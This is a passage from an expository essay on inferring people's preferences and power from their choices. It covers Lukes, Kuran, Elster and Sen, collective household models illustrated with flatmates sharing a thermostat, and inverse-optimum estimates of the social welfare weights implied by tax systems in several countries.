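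Steven Lukes rejected that presumption in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He argued that the most effective use of power is to shape people's wants so that they have no grievance, perhaps because they can't imagine an alternative or see the existing order as natural. One of his main examples is Matthew Crenson's research on air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls in 1949, while Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson found that the company had hardly needed to campaign, because its reputation for power was enough to discourage people from raising the issue. Gary's lack of a law was therefore weak evidence that its residents minded smoke less than people in East Chicago did.

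It is difficult to show that people would have wanted something else. We can fairly safely assume that they want clean air, but few disputes are so simple. Lukes proposed looking at what people do when the pressure on them eases. If India's lowest castes had accepted their position, for example, it would be hard to explain why so many of their members converted to religions that promised them equality.

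John Gaventa applied this approach in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of the coal-mining Clear Fork Valley on the border of Tennessee and Kentucky. A British-owned company had acquired most of the land in the late nineteenth century and paid very little property tax on it, while many residents were poor and depended on the company or its tenants for work and housing. Gaventa wanted to explain why there was so little open protest. Part of his answer was that people who complained could lose their jobs or homes. He also argued that the effects of power accumulate. After repeated defeats, people stopped raising issues they expected to lose, and after enough years of this, many came to see their situation as inevitable.

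His main evidence was that residents challenged the company over land, taxes and mining damage in periods when its hold weakened or they found allies outside the valley. This suggests that their earlier quiet was not agreement. Outside organisers could have brought the grievances with them, and the timing alone can't rule this out. That explanation is weaker where residents had raised the same complaints generations earlier, or had voiced them in private all along.

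Sometimes people know exactly what they want and say the opposite. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification*, and he used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. In his model, each person privately dislikes the regime to some degree but joins the opposition only when enough others have joined. Here are the thresholds, in per cent of the population, for two imaginary societies of ten people:

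| Society | Thresholds | Open opposition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| B | 0, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 10% |

In both societies one person protests whatever happens. That person is 10% of the population, which is too few to bring in anyone else. Suppose the second person becomes slightly angrier, so that their threshold falls from 20% to 10%. In society A they join, and opposition rises to 20%. That brings in the third person, whose joining brings in the fourth, and so on until 90% of the population is protesting. In society B the second person also joins, but the third is waiting for 30%, so opposition stops at 20%.

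Before the change, observers could not have told these societies apart, because both looked content. Their members couldn't have either, because each knew only their own threshold. Kuran's model is hard to test, since researchers can seldom measure thresholds in advance, but it explains how a stable public consensus can provide almost no evidence of private opinion. The model also applies to a shared flat. Ben and Chloe may each dislike the cleaning rota but defend it because each thinks the other two like it.

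These people were all present, but others leave no trace in the state of a place. A fourth tenant may have moved out after one cold winter. A wheelchair user may have viewed the flat and not applied because of the stairs, and nobody in a wheelchair helped to make the path across the lawn. The flat would look the same whether these people wanted 18 degrees or 24, so its state is no evidence of their preferences, just as the vase far from Alice's route was no evidence of hers. A program that explains the flat by its occupants' wishes will leave the excluded people out rather than attribute the wrong preferences to them, and nothing in its calculation will suggest that anyone is missing.

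### Sour grapes

Kuran's protesters wanted change all along, but in other cases people stop wanting it. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable. He used the term *adaptive preference formation* for cases where people's wants adjust to what they can get, through a psychological process they neither choose nor notice. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. He thought it usually works by making the unavailable option look worse, not by making the available one look better.

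He was criticizing the view that a society does well when it satisfies people's wants. On that view, leaving the fox without grapes he doesn't want does him no harm. But the only reason the fox doesn't want them is that he can't have them, so his lack of desire is a poor justification for keeping them out of reach.

The same process also makes it hard to learn people's preferences by asking them. After two winters at 18 degrees, Ben may sincerely say that he likes 18. He may have adapted in Elster's sense, or he may have discovered that he sleeps better in a cool room. Elster suggested telling adaptation from learning by checking whether the change reverses when the options do. Suppose Ben spends a winter in his own flat and soon sets the heating to 21. If he then moves back and again comes to prefer 18, his wants are following his circumstances. If he instead keeps his own flat at 18, his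 preference probably came from learning. The test requires that he get the other option, which people in the most restricted circumstances rarely do.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has used adaptation to argue against measuring well-being by satisfaction. He often cites a survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers surveyed, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen considers it very unlikely that the widows were healthier, given how badly widows in the region generally fared. He concludes that they had come to expect so little that they did not describe their condition as poor health. We can't tell from the survey how much of the gap was due to adaptation, since some of the widows may have thought it improper or pointless to complain.

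In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for most of her working life. Only men at the kiln could move up to better-paid work moulding the bricks. Nussbaum reports that Jayamma did not protest or regard this as unjust, but accepted it as the way things were. Nussbaum concludes from such cases that a just society can't be defined by what people happen to want. She proposes a list of things that everyone should be able to do, such as living in good health and taking part in politics.

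The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a British think tank that supports free markets, objects to this kind of argument in *Amartya Sen as paternalist*. It argues that we move towards a dangerous form of paternalism once we stop accepting people's choices as a reasonable sign of what they value. An official who is sure that a woman would want something else if she were free can use this belief to overrule her.

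The philosopher Harriet Baber makes a different objection, that many supposed cases of adaptation involve no change of preference. A woman who puts up with low pay may be making the best of bad options and would take a better job at once if offered one. In that case, calling her preferences deformed is insulting and mistaken, because nothing is wrong with what she wants. Baber's explanation and Nussbaum's both fit the woman's behaviour, even her silence, so whether a particular woman has adapted or is only being realistic has to be settled case by case, preferably by asking her and seeing what she does when her options improve.

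The worry about paternalism is strongest when someone proposes to override a choice, but Sen and Nussbaum mostly recommend adding options. Nussbaum says governments should make sure people can do the things on her list, and let them decide whether to. Someone with plenty of food may choose to fast, which is different from starving. If Jayamma could train as a moulder and still chose to carry bricks, that would be much better evidence of what she wants than her accepting the job when women could get no other. Adding options doesn't remove paternalism entirely, because somebody still has to decide which options are worth providing.

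### What staying put does show

When Ana switches on her heater, the stranger may conclude that she prefers having it on to having it off, given what she expects Ben to do and what she thinks her options are. Both sides of the dispute about revealed preference could accept this inference, but it compares only two actions open to her. The stranger learns almost nothing from it about how she ranks whole arrangements.

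The two heaters can be in four combinations, which makes six pairs that Ana could rank. With her own switch, she can choose between the two combinations in only two of these pairs, one for each setting of Ben's heater. A single evening provides evidence about one pair. With a third tenant and a third heater, there are eight combinations and 28 pairs. Ana can then choose within four pairs, and an evening still provides evidence about only one. She can never choose alone between all heaters on and all heaters off, the pair that matters most for judging the arrangement.

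Elections have the same structure. Hausman notes that people's votes depend on who they want to win, but no single voter chooses the winner. Past votes help predict future ones only to the extent that they are evidence of what voters think of the candidates and their policies.

A defender of revealed preference can define Ana's preference as what she *would* pick if someone let her choose the whole arrangement. By this definition, she prefers both heaters off. Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice is only a prediction about a choice. The dispute makes little difference to the stranger, who has no record of Ana choosing between arrangements and would need to see her face such a choice. If the landlord offered to remove both heaters, but only if both tenants signed, each signature would be evidence that the tenant preferred a flat with no heaters to one with two.

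Staying in the flat is also each tenant's own choice, and it applies to the arrangement as a whole. It shows that Ben prefers living there, with the heaters, the rent and the rota, to the best alternative he believes he could get. If he could easily find a similar flat on the next street, his staying suggests that the arrangement suits him quite well. If moving would cost him the equivalent of €5 an evening, he will put up with much more than the €1 he loses on the heaters.

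## When can each member's preferences and power be recovered from a group's choices?

Ben's decision to stay shows that he prefers the flat to the alternatives he knows of, but not how much say he has in running it. Economists who want to measure both preferences and power usually assume that a household reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome. If some change would benefit Ana without harming Ben, they have already made it. Pierre-André Chiappori built the *collective model* of the household on this assumption in 1988. In a household of two, the members act as if they were maximising

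w(p, y, z) × U_A + (1 − w(p, y, z)) × U_B

within their budget. U_A and U_B are Ana's and Ben's utilities, and w is Ana's Pareto weight. The weight can change with prices p, with the household's income y, and with other circumstances z, such as whose name is on the lease. The model doesn't specify how the two reach a decision. They may bargain, take turns or follow a custom, provided the result is efficient.

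Economists traditionally treated the household as one person, an approach called the *unitary model*. It is the special case of the collective model in which the weights never change, both members want the same things, or one member decides everything. In the unitary model, €100 paid to Ana affects the household's spending the same way as €100 paid to Ben. In the collective model, the recipient can matter because having an income may give a person more say.

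The models also make different predictions about price changes. Suppose the price of coffee rises by €1 and the household is compensated for the lost purchasing power. In the unitary model, its tea purchases change by exactly as much as its coffee purchases would after a compensated €1 rise in the price of tea. A two-person household can break this rule because a price change may also shift power, but only in limited ways, since every shift in power works through the single number w. *The Micro Economics of Group Behavior* (Chiappori and Ekeland, 2005) uses this restriction to characterise what an efficient group can do. The collective model is therefore testable if the household buys enough different goods. In a review of the field, *Individual-Level Inequality*, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2026) report that Canadian and Dutch data favour the collective model over the unitary one.

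Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel (2006) point out in *Estimating Consumption Economies of Scale, Adult Equivalence Scales, and Household Bargaining Power* that the size of a Pareto weight depends on the arbitrary scale of the utilities. If we double all of Ana's utility numbers and halve her weight relative to Ben's, the household's choices stay the same. A weight of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that Ana has three times as much power as Ben. A change in the weight is easier to interpret, because if Ana's weight rises while the scales stay fixed, her position has improved.

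### A shift in power on the thermostat

Changes in power can also reveal preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights and heat the flat to 20 degrees. Then the lease moves into Ana's name, her weight rises to 0.75, and the setting falls to 19. If their ideal temperatures are a and b, the stranger now has two equations:

0.5a + 0.5b = 20

0.75a + 0.25b = 19

The only solution is a = 18 and b = 22, so the stranger has recovered both tenants' ideal temperatures, although neither ever chose the temperature alone.

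The calculation works because he knows both weights. If he knows only that the weights began equal and that Ana then gained some power, many other households fit the same two readings:

| Ana's ideal | Ben's ideal | Ana's weight before | Ana's weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 21 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 22 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 17 | 23 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

In every row, Ana wants a cooler room than Ben does. From a shift in power of unknown size, the stranger can therefore tell which tenant wants the cooler room, but not how far apart their preferences are. If the reading had stayed at 20, the stranger would have learned even less, because the tenants might agree or the lease might not have changed their power.

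The lease is a distribution factor if it changes only power. Researchers have used divorce laws, the wealth each spouse brought to the marriage, and the local ratio of men to women as distribution factors. The ratio affects how easily each spouse could find another partner. *Intrahousehold Bargaining Power and Leisure Externalities using the PSID 1968-2011* (Wheeler, 2015) summarises a study of American couples by Chiappori, Bernard Fortin and Guy Lacroix. They estimated that husbands transferred $2,163 more to their wives, on average, when the male share of the population was one percentage point higher, and $4,310 more where divorce law favoured women.

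Good distribution factors are hard to find. If the new lease also makes Ana pay the heating bill, she may turn the heating down to save money, so the fall to 19 is no longer evidence about her ideal temperature. *Sharing rule identification for general collective consumption models* (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an age difference between spouses, which could affect their tastes as well as their bargaining power.

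An observer with two candidate factors can partly check whether they affect only power. In a household of two, both factors have to act through the same weight, so their effects must be proportional across everything the household buys. Suppose moving the lease lowers the thermostat by one degree and raises spending on coffee by €2 a week. If a change in Ana's savings lowers the thermostat by half a degree, it should raise spending on coffee by about €1. If coffee spending falls instead, at least one of the changes is affecting something besides power, or the household isn't efficient.

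### Why group behaviour usually fits many stories

Chiappori and Ekeland consider an observer who knows exactly what the group would buy in total at every set of prices, but not who consumes what. They prove that, in general, infinitely many combinations of preferences and weights produce the same purchases.

Two rows of the thermostat table show how this happens. Start with the household whose ideals are 18 and 22. Now imagine a slightly spiteful version of it, in which Ana's utility is U_A − 0.2U_B and Ben's is U_B − 0.2U_A. Each still cares mostly about their own comfort but also slightly dislikes the other's. Their ideals move apart to 17 and 23. When the original Ana has a weight of 0.75, give the spiteful one a weight of 0.67, and the sum that the household maximises is

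0.67(U_A − 0.2U_B) + 0.33(U_B − 0.2U_A) = 0.6U_A + 0.2U_B

This again counts Ana's comfort three times as much as Ben's, so both households choose 19 degrees. Whatever weight the original Ana has, some weight for the spiteful Ana leads to the same choice. Chiappori and Ekeland use the same kind of mixture in their proof for shared goods. Any small enough amount of mixing works, so there are infinitely many possible explanations.

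The observer can't even tell from the household's total purchases whether its members share the goods or consume them separately. Any purchases that fit an efficient household where all goods are shared also fit one where all goods are private, although the two arrangements affect each member very differently.

We can rule out the mixtures if we also know that some goods are *exclusive*, meaning that only one member consumes them. Suppose the household buys oat milk, which only Ana drinks, and Ben doesn't care how much of it she has. Mixing some of Ana's utility into Ben's would make him care about her oat milk, which contradicts what we know. Chiappori and Ekeland prove that if each member has at least one exclusive good and all the other goods are shared, the group's purchases generally determine everyone's preferences and, once we fix the scales of the utilities, the weights. The exceptions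 are cases where the weights vary with prices in one particular way. The result also holds for larger groups and doesn't require a distribution factor.

This result is surprisingly strong, but it requires the observer to know which goods are exclusive and how purchases respond to many different prices, and a thermostat reading provides neither.

### Dividing the money

The problem changes if the members consume everything separately. Ana and Ben get the same temperature in a shared living room but may value it differently. Ana might be willing to pay €4 a week for one more degree and Ben €6. An efficient household turns up the heating until the total they would pay for another degree no longer exceeds its cost. With a private good such as coffee, both face the same price per cup but can drink different amounts.

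If all goods are private and no member minds what the others consume, an efficient household behaves as if it first divided its money and then let each member spend their part independently. Economists call this division the *sharing rule*. It is often a better measure of power than a Pareto weight, because it is in euros and doesn't depend on how we scale anyone's utility.

Exclusive goods also help an observer to recover the sharing rule. Suppose only Ana pays for swimming and only Ben buys guitar strings. The stranger sees how spending on each changes when the household receives an extra €100, and when the lease moves into Ana's name:

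| Change | Spending on swimming | Spending on guitar strings |
|---|---|---|
| The household receives an extra €100 | +€6 | +€8 |
| The lease moves to Ana | +€3 | −€6 |

The lease doesn't alter the price of swimming or how much Ana likes it, so it can affect her swimming only by changing how much money she has. Its effect is half that of the extra €100, so it must bring her half of what she gets from the €100. The lease lowers Ben's spending by three quarters as much as the €100 raised it, so it must cost him three quarters of what he gets from the €100. If Ana gets s euros of the €100, she gains s/2 from the lease and Ben loses 0.75(100 − s). These amounts must be equal, so s is 60 and the transfer is €30. The stranger can therefore infer that Ana gets €60 of the extra €100 and Ben gets €40, without observing the split. The calculation assumes that each tenant's spending changes in proportion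 to small changes in their money.

He still doesn't know how much each tenant had to begin with. Ana might have €300 a month, or she might have €280 and need €20 less food to be equally satisfied, while Ben has €20 more and needs €20 more food. The household's purchases would be the same either way. Chiappori and Ekeland call this uncertainty "welfare irrelevant" because it doesn't affect whether a given change makes Ana better or worse off. When the household buys several private goods that aren't exclusive, the unknown amount can vary with their prices, but the conclusion still holds. They reach a similar conclusion for households with both private and shared goods, if there are exclusive goods and a distribution factor.

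The remaining uncertainty does matter for other purposes, such as measuring poverty. Cherchye and colleagues call it unfortunate that analysts can recover only changes in the sharing rule from distribution factors, since they need its level to count the poor. A government could know that a benefit would help Ana without knowing whether she is below the poverty line.

They found that consistency alone can narrow the possibilities, even without exclusive goods or distribution factors. The household that bought more tea when tea was expensive is an example. Each week, Ana and Ben could have bought the other week's shopping for less. So at the first week's prices, at least one tenant's basket must have cost more than their own basket from the second week. That tenant could have afforded the second week's basket but chose something else, so they were better off in the first week. By the same argument,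 at least one tenant was better off in the second week. A consistent person can't be better off in each week than in the other, so one tenant did better in the first week and the other in the second. The stranger can conclude this without knowing who drank what, but he can't tell which tenant did better in which week.

With many goods and prices, the same reasoning rules out many ways of dividing the money, because they would make somebody's choices inconsistent. Cherchye and colleagues applied it to estimated spending patterns of American couples. For more than three quarters of the couples, a person's highest and lowest possible shares were less than five percentage points apart. According to the 2026 review, the later, published version found that 11% of childless couples were below the household poverty line, but between 15% and 18% of the individuals were poor. Women were poor substantially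 more often than men.

Another approach uses the choices people make when they live alone. If Ana kept her previous flat at 18 degrees and Ben kept his at 22, the stranger could take these as their ideals and infer equal weights from a shared setting of 20. This works only if living together doesn't change what they like. Browning and colleagues make a similar assumption about spending as a whole, and estimate how couples share from the purchases of single men, single women and couples. Their model also allows for goods that people share only partly. For example, a couple may drive together only on some days, and someone who stays at home all day uses more of the heating than someone who goes out to work.

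Later methods need data only on families, but they make other assumptions about tastes. In Malawi, Geoffrey Dunbar, Arthur Lewbel and Krishna Pendakur estimated that about 60% of men, 85% of women and more than 95% of children were poor. If household members shared equally, the estimated overall rate would be 91%. They had to assume that members' shares don't depend on the household's total spending, and that people's tastes for a good such as clothing are similar in certain ways. The gap between men and children is large, but its exact size depends on these assumptions.

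### Who receives the money

In the 1970s, the British government began paying a child benefit to the wife instead of the husband. Each family's total income stayed the same, so the unitary model predicts no effect on spending. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales compared household spending before and after the change. Wheeler reports that spending on women's and children's clothing rose significantly, and the 2026 review describes a shift from men's clothing to women's and children's.

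This is good evidence against treating the household as one person, but weaker evidence about the exact preferences of husbands and wives. A before-and-after comparison may pick up other changes in family life during those years. Parents may also have felt that money labelled as a child benefit should go to children, although the label doesn't explain the extra spending on women's clothing. Even if a shift in power was the only cause, we don't know how far the weights moved, just as the stranger knows that Ana gained some power but not how much.

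Esther Duflo studied a much larger transfer in *Grandmothers and Granddaughters* (2003). In the early 1990s, South Africa extended its old-age pension to many Black people who had not received it before. The payment was about twice the median income per person in rural areas, and many pensioners lived with young grandchildren. Duflo compared the height and weight of children in households with and without an eligible pensioner. Pensions paid to women substantially improved girls' measurements but had little effect on boys', and she found no similar effect of pensions paid to men. The recipient's sex is a plausible distribution factor, but households with a grandmother may also differ from those with a grandfather in other ways, such as who looks after the children.

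A few surveys ask people directly what they spend on themselves. The 2026 review gives figures for Dutch couples with children, in 2009, and for Japanese couples, from 1993 to 2013:

| | Dutch wives | Dutch husbands | Japanese wives | Japanese husbands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private spending per month | €303 | €311 | ¥36,711 | ¥77,650 |
| Paid work and commuting, hours per week | 28.5 | 47.7 | 29.7 | 62.7 |

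Dutch husbands and wives seem to spend almost the same amount on themselves, while Japanese husbands spend more than twice as much as their wives. Some of the Japanese gap may reflect lunches and other costs of working long hours rather than power. Work at home partly offsets the difference in paid work. Dutch wives do 36 hours of child care and housework a week and their husbands 21, so their total hours of work are fairly close, at about 65 and 68. Japanese wives spend 26% of their week on work at home, and their husbands 4%.

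Averages can also hide large differences between couples. In Belgium, women account for about half of private spending overall. But when researchers divided couples into four groups by the woman's share, her share averaged about 35% in the lowest group and 61% in the highest.

In both the Dutch and the Japanese surveys, about 79% of household spending is shared, including spending on children. The records don't show how much each partner values what this money buys. A Dutch couple with equal private budgets may live in a house that both love or in one that only the husband wanted. Records of private spending therefore help explain only the smaller part of the budget, and an observer still needs a model to interpret the rest.

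### Do households reach efficient outcomes?

All of these methods assume efficiency, but people can fall short of it, for example when they hide income from each other. Suppose Ben earns €100 in overtime and doesn't tell Ana, because she would want to spend some of it on heating. He spends it on things he values less than a warmer flat, and they both stay colder than they would if he could offer her a reliable deal. An observer who assumes efficiency will underestimate how much they want warmth. The 2026 review cites evidence that household members conceal income and spending from one another, and that this is related to their bargaining power.

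Another is limited commitment, where people can't guarantee that they will keep an agreement. Ana could support Ben through a year of training in return for a share of his higher salary afterwards. Both would gain, but once he has the salary he might leave or insist on a new arrangement. If Ana refuses for this reason, an observer might wrongly conclude that neither of them valued the training. In models of this problem, the weights can also change as each person's alternatives improve or get worse, so a weight estimated in one year may not apply in the next.

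Several studies have concluded that farming families in West Africa do not allocate resources efficiently. They found that families could have produced more by distributing resources differently among members' plots, and that spouses did not fully insure each other against bad luck. Other economists have challenged these conclusions, and work on families in Burkina Faso supports the view that household consumption is efficient.

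*Feed the children* (Cherchye, Chiappori and colleagues, 2021) compared cooperative and non-cooperative behaviour more directly, in an experiment with 424 couples from two poor settlements in Nairobi. Each spouse first made 11 decisions alone, dividing a budget between money for themselves and nutritious meals for one of their children. The budget and the price of the meals varied. The couple then made the same 11 decisions together and also chose how to split the money they kept. One of the 33 decisions, drawn at random, determined what they received.

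The non-cooperative model assumes that each spouse decides separately how much to contribute to the child's meals, so each relies on the other's contribution and ignores the other's pleasure in seeing the child well fed. The couple would then usually buy fewer meals than either spouse would buy with the whole budget. An efficient couple should choose an amount between those each spouse would choose alone. On average, wives deciding alone put 32% of the budget towards meals, husbands deciding alone put 37%, and couples deciding together put 35%. The non-cooperative prediction held in fewer than 5% of cases.

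The researchers also tested whether consistent preferences could explain each couple's choices. The collective model fitted the joint decisions of 93.8% of couples, compared with 88% for the unitary model. This gap means little by itself because the collective model is more flexible, so random choices would pass its test more often. Only 49.9% of couples passed a harder test, which required the same two sets of preferences to explain all 33 decisions. A couple could fail this test and still be efficient, because it assumes that neither spouse cares directly about the other's spending money, and some spouses probably did.

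The experiment shows that couples can cooperate when they both see all the money and somebody else carries out their decision. At home, they have more opportunity to hide income or break promises. The results also complicate the usual interpretation of the British benefit, that mothers care more than fathers about spending on children. In Nairobi the husbands chose more meals, so giving them more power would probably have helped the children. The effect of shifting power depends on what each member of the couple wants, which an observer can't assume from their sex.

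Ordinary surveys are less able than experiments to show whether household members cooperate. *Engel curves of noncooperative households* examines how a household's total purchases vary with its income and with distribution factors. A collective model can produce every pattern that a non-cooperative model can, and some that a non-cooperative model can't. Purchases can therefore rule out non-cooperative behavior, but a good fit to the collective model doesn't prove that the members cooperate.

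If the observer assumed that Ana and Ben's two bedroom heaters were an efficient arrangement, he would overestimate how much at least one of them values warmth, whatever weights he chose.

Cherchye and colleagues conclude in the 2026 review that departures from efficiency are typically modest, and they treat efficiency as a useful starting assumption. They developed many of these methods themselves, and they acknowledge that few studies have directly compared cooperative and non-cooperative models. Assuming efficiency seems safest for routine spending that both partners can see, and riskier for hidden money or long-term promises.

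### Detecting coordination among machines

Engineers have begun to use the same kind of test on groups whose members aren't human. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, consider a radar tracking several drones. The drones may have different goals, but they share a limit on how detectable they can be as a group. The radar's settings act as prices, because they determine how much of this limit each manoeuvre uses up, and the manoeuvres act as purchases. Snow and Krishnamurthy call the drones coordinated if they maximise a weighted sum of their utilities within the limit.

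An analyst records how each drone responds as the radar's settings change, and a program checks whether any set of utility functions would make all the responses efficient. If so, the program reconstructs utilities that fit, and the analyst can use them to predict what the drones will do next. Radar measurements are noisy, so even a perfectly coordinated group might fail this check. Snow and Krishnamurthy add a statistical test that allows for noise and a way of choosing utilities that keeps the worst likely error small. They demonstrate the method in simulations and suggest it could also apply to mobile-phone networks, teams of self-driving vehicles and power grids.

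The analyst has an advantage over someone studying a household, because the radar measures each drone separately, while a shopping receipt shows only the total. But passing the test doesn't show that the drones communicate. Two flatmates who divide their money once and then shop separately for private goods reach an efficient outcome without discussing their purchases. Similarly, drones that each had a fixed allowance of detectability and ignored one another could look coordinated to the analyst.

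## Whose interests do tax systems and public policies reflect?

Many people with different interests and unequal power also shape a country's tax system. Economists who study households assume an efficient outcome and ask whose preferences would explain it. Bourguignon and Spadaro (2007), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, ask a similar question about taxes and benefits in France. Standard tax theory starts with social welfare weights, which are judgements about how much an extra euro is worth in different people's hands, and works out the best tax rates. Bourguignon and Spadaro instead start with the actual rates, assume that the government chose them as the best way to achieve its aims, and solve for the weights that would make this true. Economists call this the *inverse-optimum method*.

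The weights average 1 over the whole population. If top earners have a weight of 0.5, the government is indifferent between giving one of them €1 and dividing 50 cents equally among everyone.

### What a top tax rate implies

Even a government that cared nothing for the rich would not take all their income, because people earn less, or report less, when they keep less of it. Suppose a country taxes income above €100,000 at 50%, and the people above this threshold earn €200,000 on average. If the government raised the rate to 51% and nobody changed their behaviour, these top earners would pay an average of €1,000 more, which is 1% of the €100,000 above the threshold.

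But top earners would now keep 49 cents of each additional euro instead of 50, which is 2% less. If their reported income falls by 0.25% for every 1% fall in the share they keep, it falls by 0.5%, or €1,000, and the government loses about €500 in tax on that income. The government gains only €500 overall, while each top earner is about €1,000 worse off because of the extra tax. The lost earnings matter little to them, since they also avoid the effort of earning the money. If the government is content with a rate of 50%, it must value €1,000 in a top earner's pocket the same as €500 of public money, which means its weight on top earners is 0.5.

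Bastani and Lundberg (2017), in *Political preferences for redistribution in Sweden*, give the general formula:

g = 1 − a × e × τ/(1 − τ)

Here g is the weight on top earners and τ is the top marginal tax rate, the tax on an additional euro. The *elasticity of taxable income*, e, is the percentage by which people's reported income rises when the share they keep of an additional euro rises by 1%. The *Pareto parameter*, a, describes how incomes are distributed at the top. It is the average income of people above a high threshold, divided by the difference between that average and the threshold. In the example, a is 200,000/100,000, or 2. A lower value means more of the income at the top belongs to people far above the threshold.

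With a = 2 and a rate of 50%, the weight is 0.5 if e is 0.25, 0 if e is 0.5, and −0.5 if e is 0.75. A negative weight means that a tax cut would leave top earners richer and also bring in more revenue. A government that understood this and kept the rate at 50% would be giving up revenue to make the rich poorer.

The value of e that matters is the one the government believed when it set the rate. As with the thermostat, the rate therefore reflects two unknowns, which here are that belief and the weight the government puts on top earners. Suppose one government taxes top incomes at 60% and believes e is 0.1, while another taxes them at 40% and believes e is 0.5. With a = 2, the weight on top earners is 0.70 for the first government and 0.33 for the second, so the government with the higher tax puts more value on money in the hands of the rich.

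The weight a government implicitly places on top earners' extra income also depends on the income distribution, which economists can measure. With a top tax rate of 50% and a taxable income elasticity of 0.25, the implied weight is 0.63 if the distribution's Pareto parameter, a, is 1.5, roughly the American value, but only 0.13 if a is 3.5, which is typical of Sweden.

Bourguignon and Spadaro calculated weights for French workers assuming elasticities of 0.1 and 0.5, chosen to span the estimates for France. When they counted only income taxes and benefits, the weights on single workers were positive and fell with income at both elasticities. They then added health insurance contributions, which rise with earnings although the insurance is about the same for everyone. With the higher elasticity, the weight on the richest 5% became negative. The sign changed at an elasticity of about 0.35.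 They concluded that the French authorities either believed that people's work responds little to taxes or put a negative value on extra income for the rich. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a low enough elasticity makes the weights in any tax system positive, so positive weights are weak evidence that a government's choices were sensible.

### Weights in three countries

The same reasoning applies at every income level. A higher tax rate at one income discourages people who earn about that much and collects money from everyone who earns more. The weights below the top depend on how the rates and the number of earners change with income.

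A country's tax system usually mixes the decisions of many governments, so it is unclear whose aims its implied weights reflect. Dutch elections provide a clearer record. Since 1986, the main parties have voluntarily sent detailed tax and benefit proposals to the CPB, a non-partisan economic research institute, which publishes their expected effects before the vote. In *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017) calculated the weights implied by four parties' proposals for the 2002 election: the Socialist Party, the Labour Party, the Christian Democrats and the conservative-liberal VVD. They used the CPB's estimates of how people respond to taxes, which the parties also had.

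All four parties gave the most weight to people on middle incomes, though the two left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor and less to the rich than the other two. In the existing system, the weights rose with income up to about the 25th percentile, stayed level until about the median and then fell, becoming slightly negative at the top. This pattern arises partly because marginal tax rates are low for people on low earnings and rise towards the middle, where families start to lose housing and child subsidies. The shape of the income distribution contributes even more. The preference for the middle remained when Jacobs and colleagues raised or lowered the assumed responses by half, but the negative weights at the top disappeared with the smaller responses.

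Some of the results are hard to take literally. The Socialists wanted to withdraw a child subsidy completely at an income of €90,000, so the method implies that they cared much more about families just below that line than about families just above it. A simpler explanation is that they had to stop the subsidy somewhere and chose a round number, which would make the sharp change in weights a side effect.

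Bastani and Lundberg tracked the weights in Sweden from 1971 to 2012, using tax records for about 300,000 people a year and focusing on single adults without children. They assumed an elasticity of 0.2. In most years, the weights of people in work again rose with income up to about the middle of the distribution. At the top they were always negative, ranging from −6 to −0.2. They were lowest in the period when the top marginal rate, including sales and payroll taxes, reached 91%. With a = 3.5, the formula gives a weight of −6.1 at that rate. An elasticity of 0.03 instead of 0.2 would bring the weight almost to zero.

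The weight on Swedes without work varied between 1.6 and 3.3, although benefit levels were fairly stable. This can happen because the weights must average 1. If three quarters of adults work and have an average weight of 0.6, the remaining quarter must have a weight of 2.2. If a tax cut for high earners then raises the workers' average to 0.8, the weight on the others falls to 1.6. Politicians would appear to have become less concerned about people without work, even if nothing had changed for those people.

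Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, found a very different pattern in the United States between 1979 and 2010. With an elasticity of 0.3, the weight on the top 1% was above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010, and the weights were nearly the same for everyone up to the 80th percentile. Economists usually assume weights that fall much faster as income rises. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's income, a common assumption, a dollar is worth a third as much to someone on $60,000 as to someone on $20,000. For the average member of the top 1% in 2007, it is worth 3.9% as much as for the median family.

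| | Netherlands, 2002 | Sweden, 1971–2012 | United States, 1979–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Jacobs and colleagues | Bastani and Lundberg | Lockwood and Weinzierl |
| Assumed elasticity | about 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Workers with the highest weights | from the 25th percentile to the median | around the median in most years | nearly level up to the 80th percentile |
| Weight at the top | slightly negative | −6 to −0.2 | above 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010 |

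The three studies count different taxes, so small differences between countries mean little. For example, Lockwood and Weinzierl left out state taxes and the withdrawal of benefits such as food stamps, while Bastani and Lundberg included sales taxes. But the gap between the American and Swedish weights at the top is too large for these differences in accounting to explain.

### Values, power, beliefs or inertia

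The American weights could mean that the public thinks high earners deserve to keep most of their money. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, offer a framework in which the weights can reflect ideas of fairness as well as how much people benefit from an extra dollar. Lockwood and Weinzierl take this possibility seriously, arguing that the top rate is a prominent issue in American presidential elections, so narrow interests would find it harder to control than an obscure rule.

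They argue that at most two of these three claims can be true: tax policy reflects the public's values, the public thinks people respond to taxes about as much as economists estimate, and the public puts little value on extra income for the rich. For tax policy after 1986 to reflect a public that put almost no value on extra income for the top 1%, Americans would have to believe that the elasticity, which measures how strongly people respond to taxes, is from 1.0 to more than 1.4. A major review of the research puts the best estimates between 0.12 and 0.40.

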